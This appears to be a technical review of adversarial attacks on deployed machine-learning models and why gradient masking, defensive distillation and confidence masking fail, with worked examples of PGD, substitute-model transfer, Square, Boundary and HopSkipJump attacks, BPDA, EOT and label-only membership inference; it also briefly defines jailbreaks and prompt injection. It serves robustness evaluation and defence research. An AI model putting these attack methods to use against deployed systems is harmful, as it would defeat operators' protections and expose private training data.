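# Gradient masking, distillation, and detection and response as defences for deployed machine-learning models

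## Attacks on deployed models and how a defence is measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Gradient masking, distillation, and detection and response are three such defences. Gradient masking deprives an attacker of the gradient, the quantity that shows which way to change an input. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, and researchers proposed one form, defensive distillation, to resist attack. Detection and response leaves the model unchanged and monitors its traffic, so that an attack raises an alert and the operator can block it. In its taxonomy of the field, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites work that broke published examples of masked gradients, defensive distillation and attack detectors. How much such a break matters depends on what the attacker could see and how the designers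 had measured the defence.

A deployed model takes inputs from people its operator does not control. Many operators keep the model on a server and sell access to it. A customer sends an image and gets back a label such as "cat", sometimes with a score for each possible label (cat 0.93, dog 0.05). A chatbot sends back text. The weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers, usually stay on the server, though some developers publish them and others ship them inside a phone or a car. Attackers can learn from the same answers that customers pay for, so the operator cannot withhold them altogether.

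### Adversarial examples and the gradient

Write an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. Let c(x) be the label the model gives and c\*(x) the true one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call x′ an adversarial example if it lies close to x and c(x′) ≠ c\*(x). "Close" needs a measure of distance, and the commonest choice is the largest change to any single number:

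max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Mathematicians write this measure ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker may then change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Two images this close look the same to a person.

An attacker who has the model's weights finds x′ using the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per colour value, which gives how fast the loss changes as that value increases. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to adjust the image so that the loss rises, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls.

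The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats two operations: move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, then pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. (The name says "descent" although the attacker here is climbing. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label does descend, on the loss for that label.)

In a simplified example, an "image" has three values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), with ε = 0.03, α = 0.02 and a gradient of (2.0, −0.5, 0.1). The step uses only the gradient's signs, so the first and third values go up and the second goes down, giving (0.52, 0.18, 0.82). The loss rises by roughly 0.02 × (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.052. If the signs stay the same, the next step reaches (0.54, 0.16, 0.84), which is outside the limit, and the projection brings it back to (0.53, 0.17, 0.83). Changing three values gains the attacker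 very little, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values whose contributions add up, so a change too small to notice can still flip the label. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε.

All of this assumes that the gradient helps an attacker find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defence degrades the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

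### What the attacker can see

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and architecture and knows the defence. Few attackers of a commercial service have all of this, but researchers test against white-box attacks because they are the worst case. A defence that withstands them should also withstand attackers who know less. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST puts a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

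With black-box access, the attack depends on what the model returns. Scores are nearly as useful as a gradient. If raising one colour value by 0.01 lowers the score for "cat" from 0.930 to 0.928, the slope for that value is about −0.2. Doing this for every value of a CIFAR-10 image would take 3,073 queries per step, so practical attacks sample a few directions at a time. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can start from a picture that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original, discarding any move that restores the right label. Both are query attacks, which work by sending many inputs to the target. NIST reports that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With a chatbot that returns only text, the attacker has no slope to follow, and instead rewrites the request and reads the reply.

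An attacker may be able to prepare a transfer attack without querying the target. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model, often a substitute trained for the same task, and then sends them to the target. The target often makes the same mistakes, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries, although researchers have not settled the explanation.

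Transfer is less dependable outside image classification. *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), from the security firm SpecterOps, describes an attack on three detectors the firm had built to find deliberately obscured scripts in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Working as an outsider would, the tester had each detector label a fresh set of 3,000 scripts, trained substitutes on those labels and attacked the substitutes. The altered scripts fooled the substitutes thoroughly, but the real detectors still flagged them. This was partly because the substitutes were poor copies, since a label alone carries much less information than a probability like 0.73, and partly because an altered script, unlike an altered image, must still run. Returning labels without scores therefore makes the attacker's work harder, though query attacks that need only labels are still possible.

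Attackers outside the laboratory may not use these methods. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images by hand rather than computing the changes. The study covers only one detector and provides little evidence about better-funded attackers, but it is a reason not to treat white-box results as a prediction of the attacks an operator will soon face.

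### Attacks with other goals

Adversarial examples make a model give a wrong answer. Other attacks on deployed models have different goals, and some of the defences in this report were designed to counter those attacks or were later used against them.

Model extraction copies a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. An attacker may want the copy itself, to save the cost of developing a model, or may use it as the substitute in a transfer attack.

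Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones, so unusually high confidence on a record suggests that the model trained on it. If the model was trained on one clinic's patient records, a correct guess reveals that somebody was a patient there.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker may write anything, with no limit ε, and success depends on what the reply contains.

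In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an application passes to a language model, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Vassilev, a NIST researcher, describes the architecture that makes this dangerous, in which a language model reads from documents, databases and the web and can also send email or call other software. The victim is often the user, who only asked for a summary.

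### Scoring a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, within a stated ε. Strictly, an input should count only if the model gets it right for every permitted change:

c(x + δ) = c\*(x) for all δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

An attack can try only some values of δ, so when it fails, either no successful δ exists or the search missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and any error from a weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is.

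Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal. Suppose a model labels 940 of 1,000 images correctly without an attack and 740 under attack. Its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under attack, is 74%. The attack success rate, counted over the images the model labelled correctly before the attack, is 200 out of 940, or 21%. For language models, researchers mostly report the success rate, with a person or another model judging each reply. This rate depends heavily on the number of tries. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries.

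An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. White-box access alone does not make a test adaptive. A researcher can have all the weights, run stock PGD and see it fail, but unless they investigate why it failed, they won't learn whether a modified attack would succeed. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Testing against a fixed list of attacks shows only whether those attacks work. Designers tune their defences until the known attacks fail, and even when they do this in good faith, the model may be no harder to fool.

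The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how large the error is. It scores image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lists each score beside the lowest robust accuracy found in any known evaluation. Three of its CIFAR-10 entries add a component to an existing robust model. One adds a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The other two add MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in the network's internal signals.

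| Added component | Base model alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, smaller base model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, larger base model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Every addition appears to improve robustness under the fixed attacks. The evaluators then added a transfer attack from the base model for the neural ODE block, and for MeanSparse they replaced the new component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Each of the three models then scored lower than the model it was built from. The base models were tested only with standard attacks, so these results do not prove that the additions did harm, but they remove the evidence that the additions helped. A fourth entry, k-winners-take-all, keeps 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% under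 a different mix of attacks. An adaptive evaluation of another model with the same defence left 0.16%.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) argues that adaptive evaluations are valuable but very slow and impossible to standardise, and that a fixed set of attacks can estimate robustness accurately if the benchmark restricts which kinds of model it admits. Its own table supports this fairly well for ordinary networks. Where a defence's original paper had used other strong attacks, the robustness it reported usually differs from the benchmark's figure by less than a tenth of a point. The fixed set is inaccurate mainly when a defence contains something unusual, as most new defences do. *RobustBench* therefore invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, so that new defences do not simply adapt to AutoAttack, its fixed set.

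### Adversarial training, the comparison case

One defence has held up well enough to serve as the yardstick for the others. Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst loss within the limit small:

minimise over θ the average over x of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ; θ) ]

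The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their correct labels. With a ten-step attack, this takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The other two used adversarial training, and attacks reduced their accuracy no further than their designers had reported. The model of Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The second, a variant that needs less computation, kept only about 15% at half that ε, so a defence whose reported accuracy held up could still be weak. RobustBench now lists the Madry model at 44.04%. Losing only three points to several years of better attacks indicates real robustness, whereas other defences fell from high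 scores to zero.

Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. It also makes the model less accurate on unattacked inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the RobustBench models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unattacked images. Papers on robust models seldom report this comparison.

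As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 73.71%, with 93.68% on unattacked images. (Bunzel gives 75.28%, which is MeanSparse's AutoAttack figure before the correction in the table above.) The leading model is a very large network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images plus 300 million synthetic ones. An undefended network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% without an attack and 0% with one. Adversarial training has therefore gone from 44% to nearly 74%, but the best model still misclassifies about one image in four under attack, in a toy task with ten classes. The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, which could mean that progress has stalled or only that people have stopped submitting.

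## What gradient masking is, and why it is not robustness

Gradient masking takes less computation than adversarial training because it leaves the adversarial examples in place. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. A small change to the new image usually leaves the same training image closest, so the output stays constant until the label abruptly changes, and the attacker has no gradient to follow. They observed that adversarial examples that fool a smooth version of such a model often fool the model itself.

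### Rounding away the slope

A model with a single input is enough to show the effect. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, and compare two models:

smooth: score = sigmoid(20(x − 0.55))

rounded: score = sigmoid(20(q(x) − 0.55))

The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and q rounds x to the nearest 0.1. Both models output "yes" when the score is above 0.5 and "no" when it is below.

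| x | Smooth score | Smooth slope | Rounded score | Rounded slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.52 | 0.354 | 4.6 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0.450 | 5.0 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.550 | 5.0 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.646 | 4.6 | 0.731 | 0 |

Suppose an attacker starts at x = 0.52, where both models output "no", and may change x by up to 0.04. The smooth model has a positive slope there, so PGD increases x to 0.56, where the output is "yes". The rounded model has zero slope, so PGD never leaves 0.52, and a tester who ran only PGD would record the model as robust at this point. But the rounded model also outputs "yes" at 0.56, with a score of 0.731. Both models have their boundary at 0.55 and classify every x on either side of it the same way, so rounding removed the slope that PGD follows without making the model any less vulnerable.

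An attacker who suspects this can compute the slope on the smooth model and use it to attack the rounded one, or try 0.56 and check the output.

Developers create the same situation when they shrink a model to fit on a phone by storing its numbers at low precision, a step called quantisation. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so a heavily quantised network can look resistant to simple gradient attacks. But an attacker can build the adversarial example on the full-precision version and use it against the quantised one. According to the paper, such transfers are often more successful against the quantised model than against a full-precision target. If so, quantisation would make the model more vulnerable to these attacks while appearing to protect it.

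### Three ways a design can obscure its gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from how a defence is designed. They distinguish three types by cause.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences they examined, does something similar to every colour value in an image. With ten levels, it replaces each value with ten digits, and digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10. Both 0.66 and 0.69 become 1111110000, while at 0.71 the seventh digit also becomes 1. Its designers wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which some researchers blame for adversarial examples, but the code also stays constant between jumps and so passes no gradient back to the image.

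Stochastic gradients come from randomness at the time of use. For example, a defence may resize each image by a random amount before classifying it, so a gradient computed once describes only one random draw. Suppose the slope for some colour value is +1.2 under half of the draws and −1.0 under the other half. The average slope is +0.1, so the attacker should raise the value, but a single draw gives the wrong direction half the time.

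Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the input through many rounds of computation, for example by running a second network repeatedly to clean up the image. The overall gradient is the product of the slopes of the rounds, so it can become too small or too large to be much use to an attack. Fifty rounds with a slope of 0.5 each give a gradient of about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty with a slope of 1.5 give about 600 million.

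For each type, Athalye and colleagues also developed a method that recovers a usable gradient.

### Masking that nobody designed

A model can also learn to mask its gradients during training without anyone intending it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found this in models adversarially trained with a single-step attack. Developers used that attack on ImageNet, a set of large photographs in 1,000 classes, because the usual many-step attack took too much compute at the time.

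The single step depends on the gradient of the model being trained. Training minimises the loss on the images that step produces, and this loss can become small in two ways. The model can become robust, so that no image within the limit has a high loss. Or its loss surface can bend sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there no longer points towards images with a high loss and the step lands on an image that is easy to classify. The training loss does not distinguish these two outcomes, because it is not measured on any other images within the limit.

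Tramèr and colleagues tested a published ImageNet model, Inception v3, in its ordinary form and after single-step adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of images each version got wrong. Every attack stayed within a limit of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary model | After single-step training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One step along the model's own gradient | 69.6 | 26.6 |
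| One step computed on another model, Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two steps along the model's own gradient | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The single-step attack raised the trained model's error rate only from 22.0% to 26.6%, but this result overstated the model's robustness. Computing the step on Inception v4 instead raised the error rate to 36.3%, so the single-step attack worked better without access to the model's weights than with them. Taking a small random step first, to get away from the distorted region around the image, raised the error rate to 64.8%, which was higher than two steps along the gradient achieved. On the ordinary model, the two gradient steps were more effective, so it was only after training that a first step along the gradient helped the attacker less than a random one.

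The gradient was larger on average in the trained model (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so a tester can't rule out masking by checking that the gradients are nonzero.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed computing some of the training attacks on other, fixed models, whose gradients the model being trained cannot influence. On Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. White-box attacks that started with a random step or took several steps still worked about as well as before, so the method mainly helps against attackers who lack the model's weights. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, still trained on single-step attacks but added penalties for behaviour typical of masked models. They report robustness comparable to that from multi-step training.

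Rounding can also mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined classifiers for images from paper ballots and found zero gradients in two of its network designs after normal training. These models were often so confident that the computer stored their scores as exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the standard loss is proportional to the gap between the model's score and the correct one. In 32-bit arithmetic, a score rounds to exactly 1 once the winning class leads by about 17 units before the conversion to probabilities, so the gap and the gradient become zero. A standard white-box attack would have made these models look robust even though nobody had added a defence.

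Accidental masking and incorrectly computed gradients still distort robustness results. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the robustness literature, cites work by Li and colleagues that attributes inflated scores for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to masking under certain training settings. It also cites Kassis and colleagues on defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Evaluators had been computing the gradient through the generator incorrectly, so the test was at fault. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. When the researchers replaced one compressor's gradient with random noise, the attack worked about as well as before, which suggests that the original gradient carried hardly any information.

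### Whether attacks need the target's gradient

Gradient masking often removes the defended model's gradients, but an attacker can instead use the gradient of a different model, the target's scores, or only its labels. The argument that masking stops attacks by removing the gradients they need therefore rests on a false premise if it means the gradients of the model under attack.

#### The gradient of a substitute

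Papernot and colleagues tested the use of a different model on commercial services. Their attacker sees only labels and has no access to the training data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as 100 images of handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels it returns.
3. Train a substitute model on these pairs.
4. For each image, use the substitute's gradient to find the direction in which its output for that label changes, add a copy of the image moved a little in that direction, and return to step 2 with the larger set.
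5. After a few rounds, compute adversarial examples on the substitute and send them to the target.

Step 4 concentrates the queries where the answer is changing, near the target's decision boundary. (Random noise images did not work, and the substitutes learned nothing from them.)

The first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained a neural network on data its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 digit images and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. They then trained a substitute, starting from 150 other images. The substitute reached only 81.20% accuracy, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built using it. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute reached 67.00% accuracy and the attack succeeded 78.72% of the time. An attack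 can therefore succeed with an inaccurate substitute, provided its decision boundary is roughly where the target's is.

They repeated the attack on digit classifiers trained by Amazon's and Google's services. The substitute was either a neural network or a logistic regression, a much simpler model. The last row of the table shows the results with two refinements that make each query more useful.

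| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, refined | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

These rates come from an easy setting. The task was digit recognition, the researchers had created all the target models under their own accounts, and the limit on the change was 0.3, about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A change that large is plainly visible, though a person can still read the digit. The attack on PowerShell detectors in the previous section used much the same method and failed. The digit experiments do establish that the attack did not use the target's own gradient.

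In a second experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained a digit model on single-step adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15, then attacked it with changes of up to 0.3. The fast gradient sign method fooled the model on 10.12% of images when applied to it directly, while examples made on a substitute model fooled it on 38.54%. When they trained with changes of up to 0.3 instead, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training against very small changes masks the gradient, and that training against larger ones gives real protection. However, they tested the second claim only with single-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues later trained a digit model on a randomised single-step attack until it classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but its accuracy was only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

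Transfer works to the extent that the two models' gradients agree. Researchers measure this agreement by taking the cosine of the angle between the two gradients for the same image and averaging over many images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that adversarial examples transfer more readily when this average is positive. A masked target will score badly because its gradient is useless, but transfer can still succeed because the models share labels. An attacker can also train the substitute with a particular defence in mind. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) did so for defences that obscure gradients. Against one such defence, which randomly blanks out part of the input, it reports success rates 2 to 3.4 times those of Papernot and colleagues' method.

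#### Scores without gradients

Masking can also defeat attacks that estimate the slope from small changes in the score. In the rounding example, moving x from 0.52 to 0.53 leaves the score at 0.269, so the estimated slope is zero and the attacker needs to make larger changes to x.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses random search instead of gradients. It first adds vertical stripes to the image, each one pixel wide, with colours shifted up or down by the full limit ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel within the square to either the top or the bottom of the permitted range, and queries the target. It keeps each change only if the correct label's score falls relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong label. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, which by default allows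 10,000 queries.

Every trial changes pixel values by the full permitted amount, so a flat region around the image does not stop the search. On ImageNet the attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method of its kind. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report that it sometimes beat white-box gradient attacks on standard benchmarks. The search still needs the score to change somewhere within reach, so a defence that holds the scores constant over the whole permitted range, right up to the boundary, would slow it down. An attacker facing such a defence can use the model's predicted labels instead of its scores.

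#### Labels alone

A label-only attack starts from an input that already gets the label the attacker wants and moves it towards the original input. In the rounding example, the attacker wants the smallest x above 0.52 that gets a "yes", and knows that 0.90 gets one. The attacker halves the interval each time, trying 0.71 (yes), 0.615 (yes), 0.568 (yes), 0.544 (no) and 0.556 (yes). After five queries, the attacker knows that the boundary is between 0.544 and 0.556. The smooth model would have given the same five answers, so the rounding makes no difference to a label-only attacker.

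With thousands of inputs instead of one, the attacker must also find the direction in which the boundary is closest. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which does this with a random walk. It starts from a noise image that the target mislabels. At each step it tries a random sideways move that stays at the same distance from the original image. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the move and tries a small one towards the original, which it also keeps if the label stays wrong. It adjusts the size of its moves so that about half of the sideways ones succeed.

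On CIFAR-10 the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those from the best gradient attacks. It also succeeded against defensive distillation. Brendel and colleagues then ran it on two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. It fooled both models on the few images they present, though most of these images needed larger changes than those needed to fool ImageNet models, and some showed slight visible noise.

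The price was queries. To converge on an ImageNet model, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million predictions per image, whereas one of the gradient attacks needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. (A change too small to see took far fewer than 1.2 million.) Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced this by getting information from the failed moves as well. Their attack first finds a point x on the boundary by repeated halving, then tests B tiny random steps u₁, …, u_B from there and computes

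estimated direction = (1/B) × sum over b of φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where δ is the step size and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. About half of the steps land on each side. Their components along the boundary cancel out in the sum, and the components across it add up, so the result points into the region of wrong labels. Chen and colleagues prove that for a smooth model this direction approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks. The attack moves along it, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original image, and repeats.

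An attacker can reconstruct the direction of a gradient by knowing only whether the model's answers are right or wrong. On a CIFAR-10 model, one such attack brought around 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original images using 1,000 queries per image, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label are harder. They took 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, and still did not match them after 25,000 on ImageNet. *ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing two directions at the same distance and keeping the one that produces a wrong label, without measuring exactly where the decision boundary lies.

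Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take 11 hours and 1,000 take about half a minute.

### Withholding weights and withholding scores

Masking resembles two common practices among operators of deployed models. All three leave the decision boundary unchanged, but they differ in what the attacker has to do next.

An operator who keeps a model's weights on a server hides the gradient from outsiders, but the model still has one. If the weights leak, white-box attacks work at full strength. Until then, the attacker must build a substitute model or send queries, which costs money and gives the operator something to observe. If a masked model's weights are public, the attacker can avoid that expense and work offline for as long as necessary, without any contact the operator could observe.

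An operator that withholds a model's weights can still measure how robust the model is, because its own testers have the weights. Masking makes the gradient unreliable for those testers too. When they run PGD, they see the attack fail and may release a model that they would otherwise have fixed.

Returning labels without scores prevents the Square Attack and other attacks that rely on scores, but not label-only attacks or attacks that use a substitute model. The attacker then usually needs more queries, which helps the defence if the operator limits or monitors them.

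### Hidden scores and membership inference

Privacy research has found the same failure. Membership inference traditionally relies on the model's confidence in a record, so several defences disguise the confidence scores. MemGuard, for example, alters the scores but leaves the top label unchanged. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this approach "confidence masking" and compare it to gradient masking.

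Their attack replaces the missing score with a distance. In the smooth model from the rounding example, an input of 0.60 gets a score of 0.731 and lies 0.05 from the boundary, while an input of 0.70 gets 0.953 and lies 0.15 away. The score and the distance carry the same information, since for any model of this form

distance to the boundary = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where p is the score and ‖w‖ the size of the model's weights, here 20. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump measure exactly this distance. For deep networks the formula no longer holds exactly, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to persist: if it takes a large change to flip the label, the record was probably in the training data. A cruder version adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label survives.

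They tested the noise version on four standard datasets of records. Half of the records in each test were members of the training data, so random guessing would score 50%. The baseline guesses that every record the model gets wrong was not in the training data.

| Dataset | Baseline | Score attack, no defence | Score attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
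| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the score attack to chance but could not affect the label-only attack, because it never changes a label. Even the baseline, which requires no skill, beat the score attack on the defended model by a wide margin on three of the four datasets. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend this comparison as a warning sign, because if a sophisticated attack does worse than the baseline, the defence has disrupted the attack and the information is still leaking. MemGuard's designers had tested it with attacks tuned on unprotected models, much as designers of masked classifiers had tested theirs with standard PGD.

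The models in these experiments had small training sets and fitted them closely, which makes membership inference easier. The attack on the four datasets used 10,000 queries per record, but on CIFAR-10 about 2,500 were enough for the distance attack to match the best score attack, at roughly $0.25 per record. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, cites evidence that returning only labels does lower the accuracy of attacks. *OSLO* (2024) adds that earlier label-only attacks struggle to identify members when they may mistake only a few non-members for members. An attacker who wants to be sure about one person needs that low false-positive rate.

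The defences that did reduce the leak changed what the model had learned. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, worked consistently, and so did differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single record. Both made the model much less accurate. When they loosened the privacy setting enough to match the accuracy of an undefended model, the formal guarantee became almost meaningless. The best compromise they found was to start from a model already trained on non-private data.

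## How defences that masked gradients were broken

An attacker without the model's weights can get round masked gradients with a substitute model or with queries, while one who has the weights can recover a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues developed three ways to do this and tested them on defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They chose the nine defences that were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

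### A stand-in for the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a model. The forward pass runs the image through every step and records the results. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of those steps in reverse order. If one step has a slope of zero, as rounding does, the product is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real step in the forward pass and uses the slope of a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

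Many defences clean an image before an ordinary classifier f sees it. Call the cleaning step g, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)). The cleaned image has to resemble the original, or the classifier would fail on ordinary pictures, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest stand-in for g is therefore the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1 everywhere:

slope of f(g(x)) at x ≈ slope of f at the point g(x)

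Take the previous section's rounded model, sigmoid(20(q(x) − 0.55)), at x = 0.52, where the score is 0.269 and the true slope is zero. With the identity in place of q on the backward pass, the slope becomes

20 × 0.269 × (1 − 0.269) = 3.93

The smooth model's slope at 0.52 was 4.6, so 3.93 is not exact, but PGD uses only the slope's sign. It moves in steps of 0.02, first to 0.54, where the slope is still 3.93, and then to 0.56, where the output changes to "yes".

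When the step that blocks gradients does not return roughly its own input, the attacker looks for a differentiable function that approximates it. This substitute should replace the step only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another, presumably because the attack then targets a different model from the deployed one.

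#### Thermometer encoding

Because thermometer encoding replaces each colour value x with ten digits, the identity cannot stand in for it. For digit k, which is 1 when x exceeds k/10, Athalye and colleagues used a ramp:

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

The ramp is 0 until x reaches k/10 and then rises with a slope of 1. Rounding it up to a whole number gives the digit. (Their paper uses "floor", but rounding down would make almost every digit 0.) For a colour value of 0.66, the first six ramps have a slope of 1 and the last four a slope of 0, so the attacker adds up the network's slopes for the first six digits.

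The designers of the encoding had tested it with their own attack, which searched over the digits. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, their model kept 50% accuracy after ordinary training and 80% after adversarial training against that same attack. No model on RobustBench had reached 80% by April 2026. In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples built on a different model lowered the 80% to 67%, which should have worried them because it meant an attacker did better without the model's gradient than with it.

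BPDA reduced the ordinarily trained version's accuracy to 0%, and to 1% when it could change inputs only about half as much as permitted. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%. The model of Madry and colleagues, adversarially trained without any encoding, kept 47%, so the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the designers' attack, which was so weak that training against it did not make the model resistant to a stronger one.

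#### PixelDefend

PixelDefend cleans images with a generative model, a network that estimates how probable an image is. It searches the images within a small distance of the input for the most probable one and passes that to an ordinary classifier. The designers expected adversarial examples to be improbable, so that this search would replace them with more natural images. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. They dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline because they expected the gradient to vanish when propagated back through so many network evaluations and to take too long to compute.

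PixelDefend's cleaning step returns an image close to its input by design, so BPDA replaces that step with the identity function on the backward pass and computes the gradient through the classifier alone. This attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

### Averaging over the defence's randomness

Suppose a defence applies a random transformation t to each image before classifying it. The attacker cannot know which transformation it will draw, but usually knows how it draws them. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of k draws gives an estimate:

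∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) × sum over i of ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here E is the average over the defence's randomness, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image, and the attack draws new t₁, …, t_k at every step.

In the previous section's example, where the slope was equally likely to be +1.2 or −1.0, one draw gives the right direction 50% of the time. Averaging 10 draws gives it about 62% of the time, 100 draws about 82%, and 1,000 draws almost always. This is a hard case because the average slope is small compared with the spread. Even when individual steps are unreliable, their errors partly cancel over a long attack.

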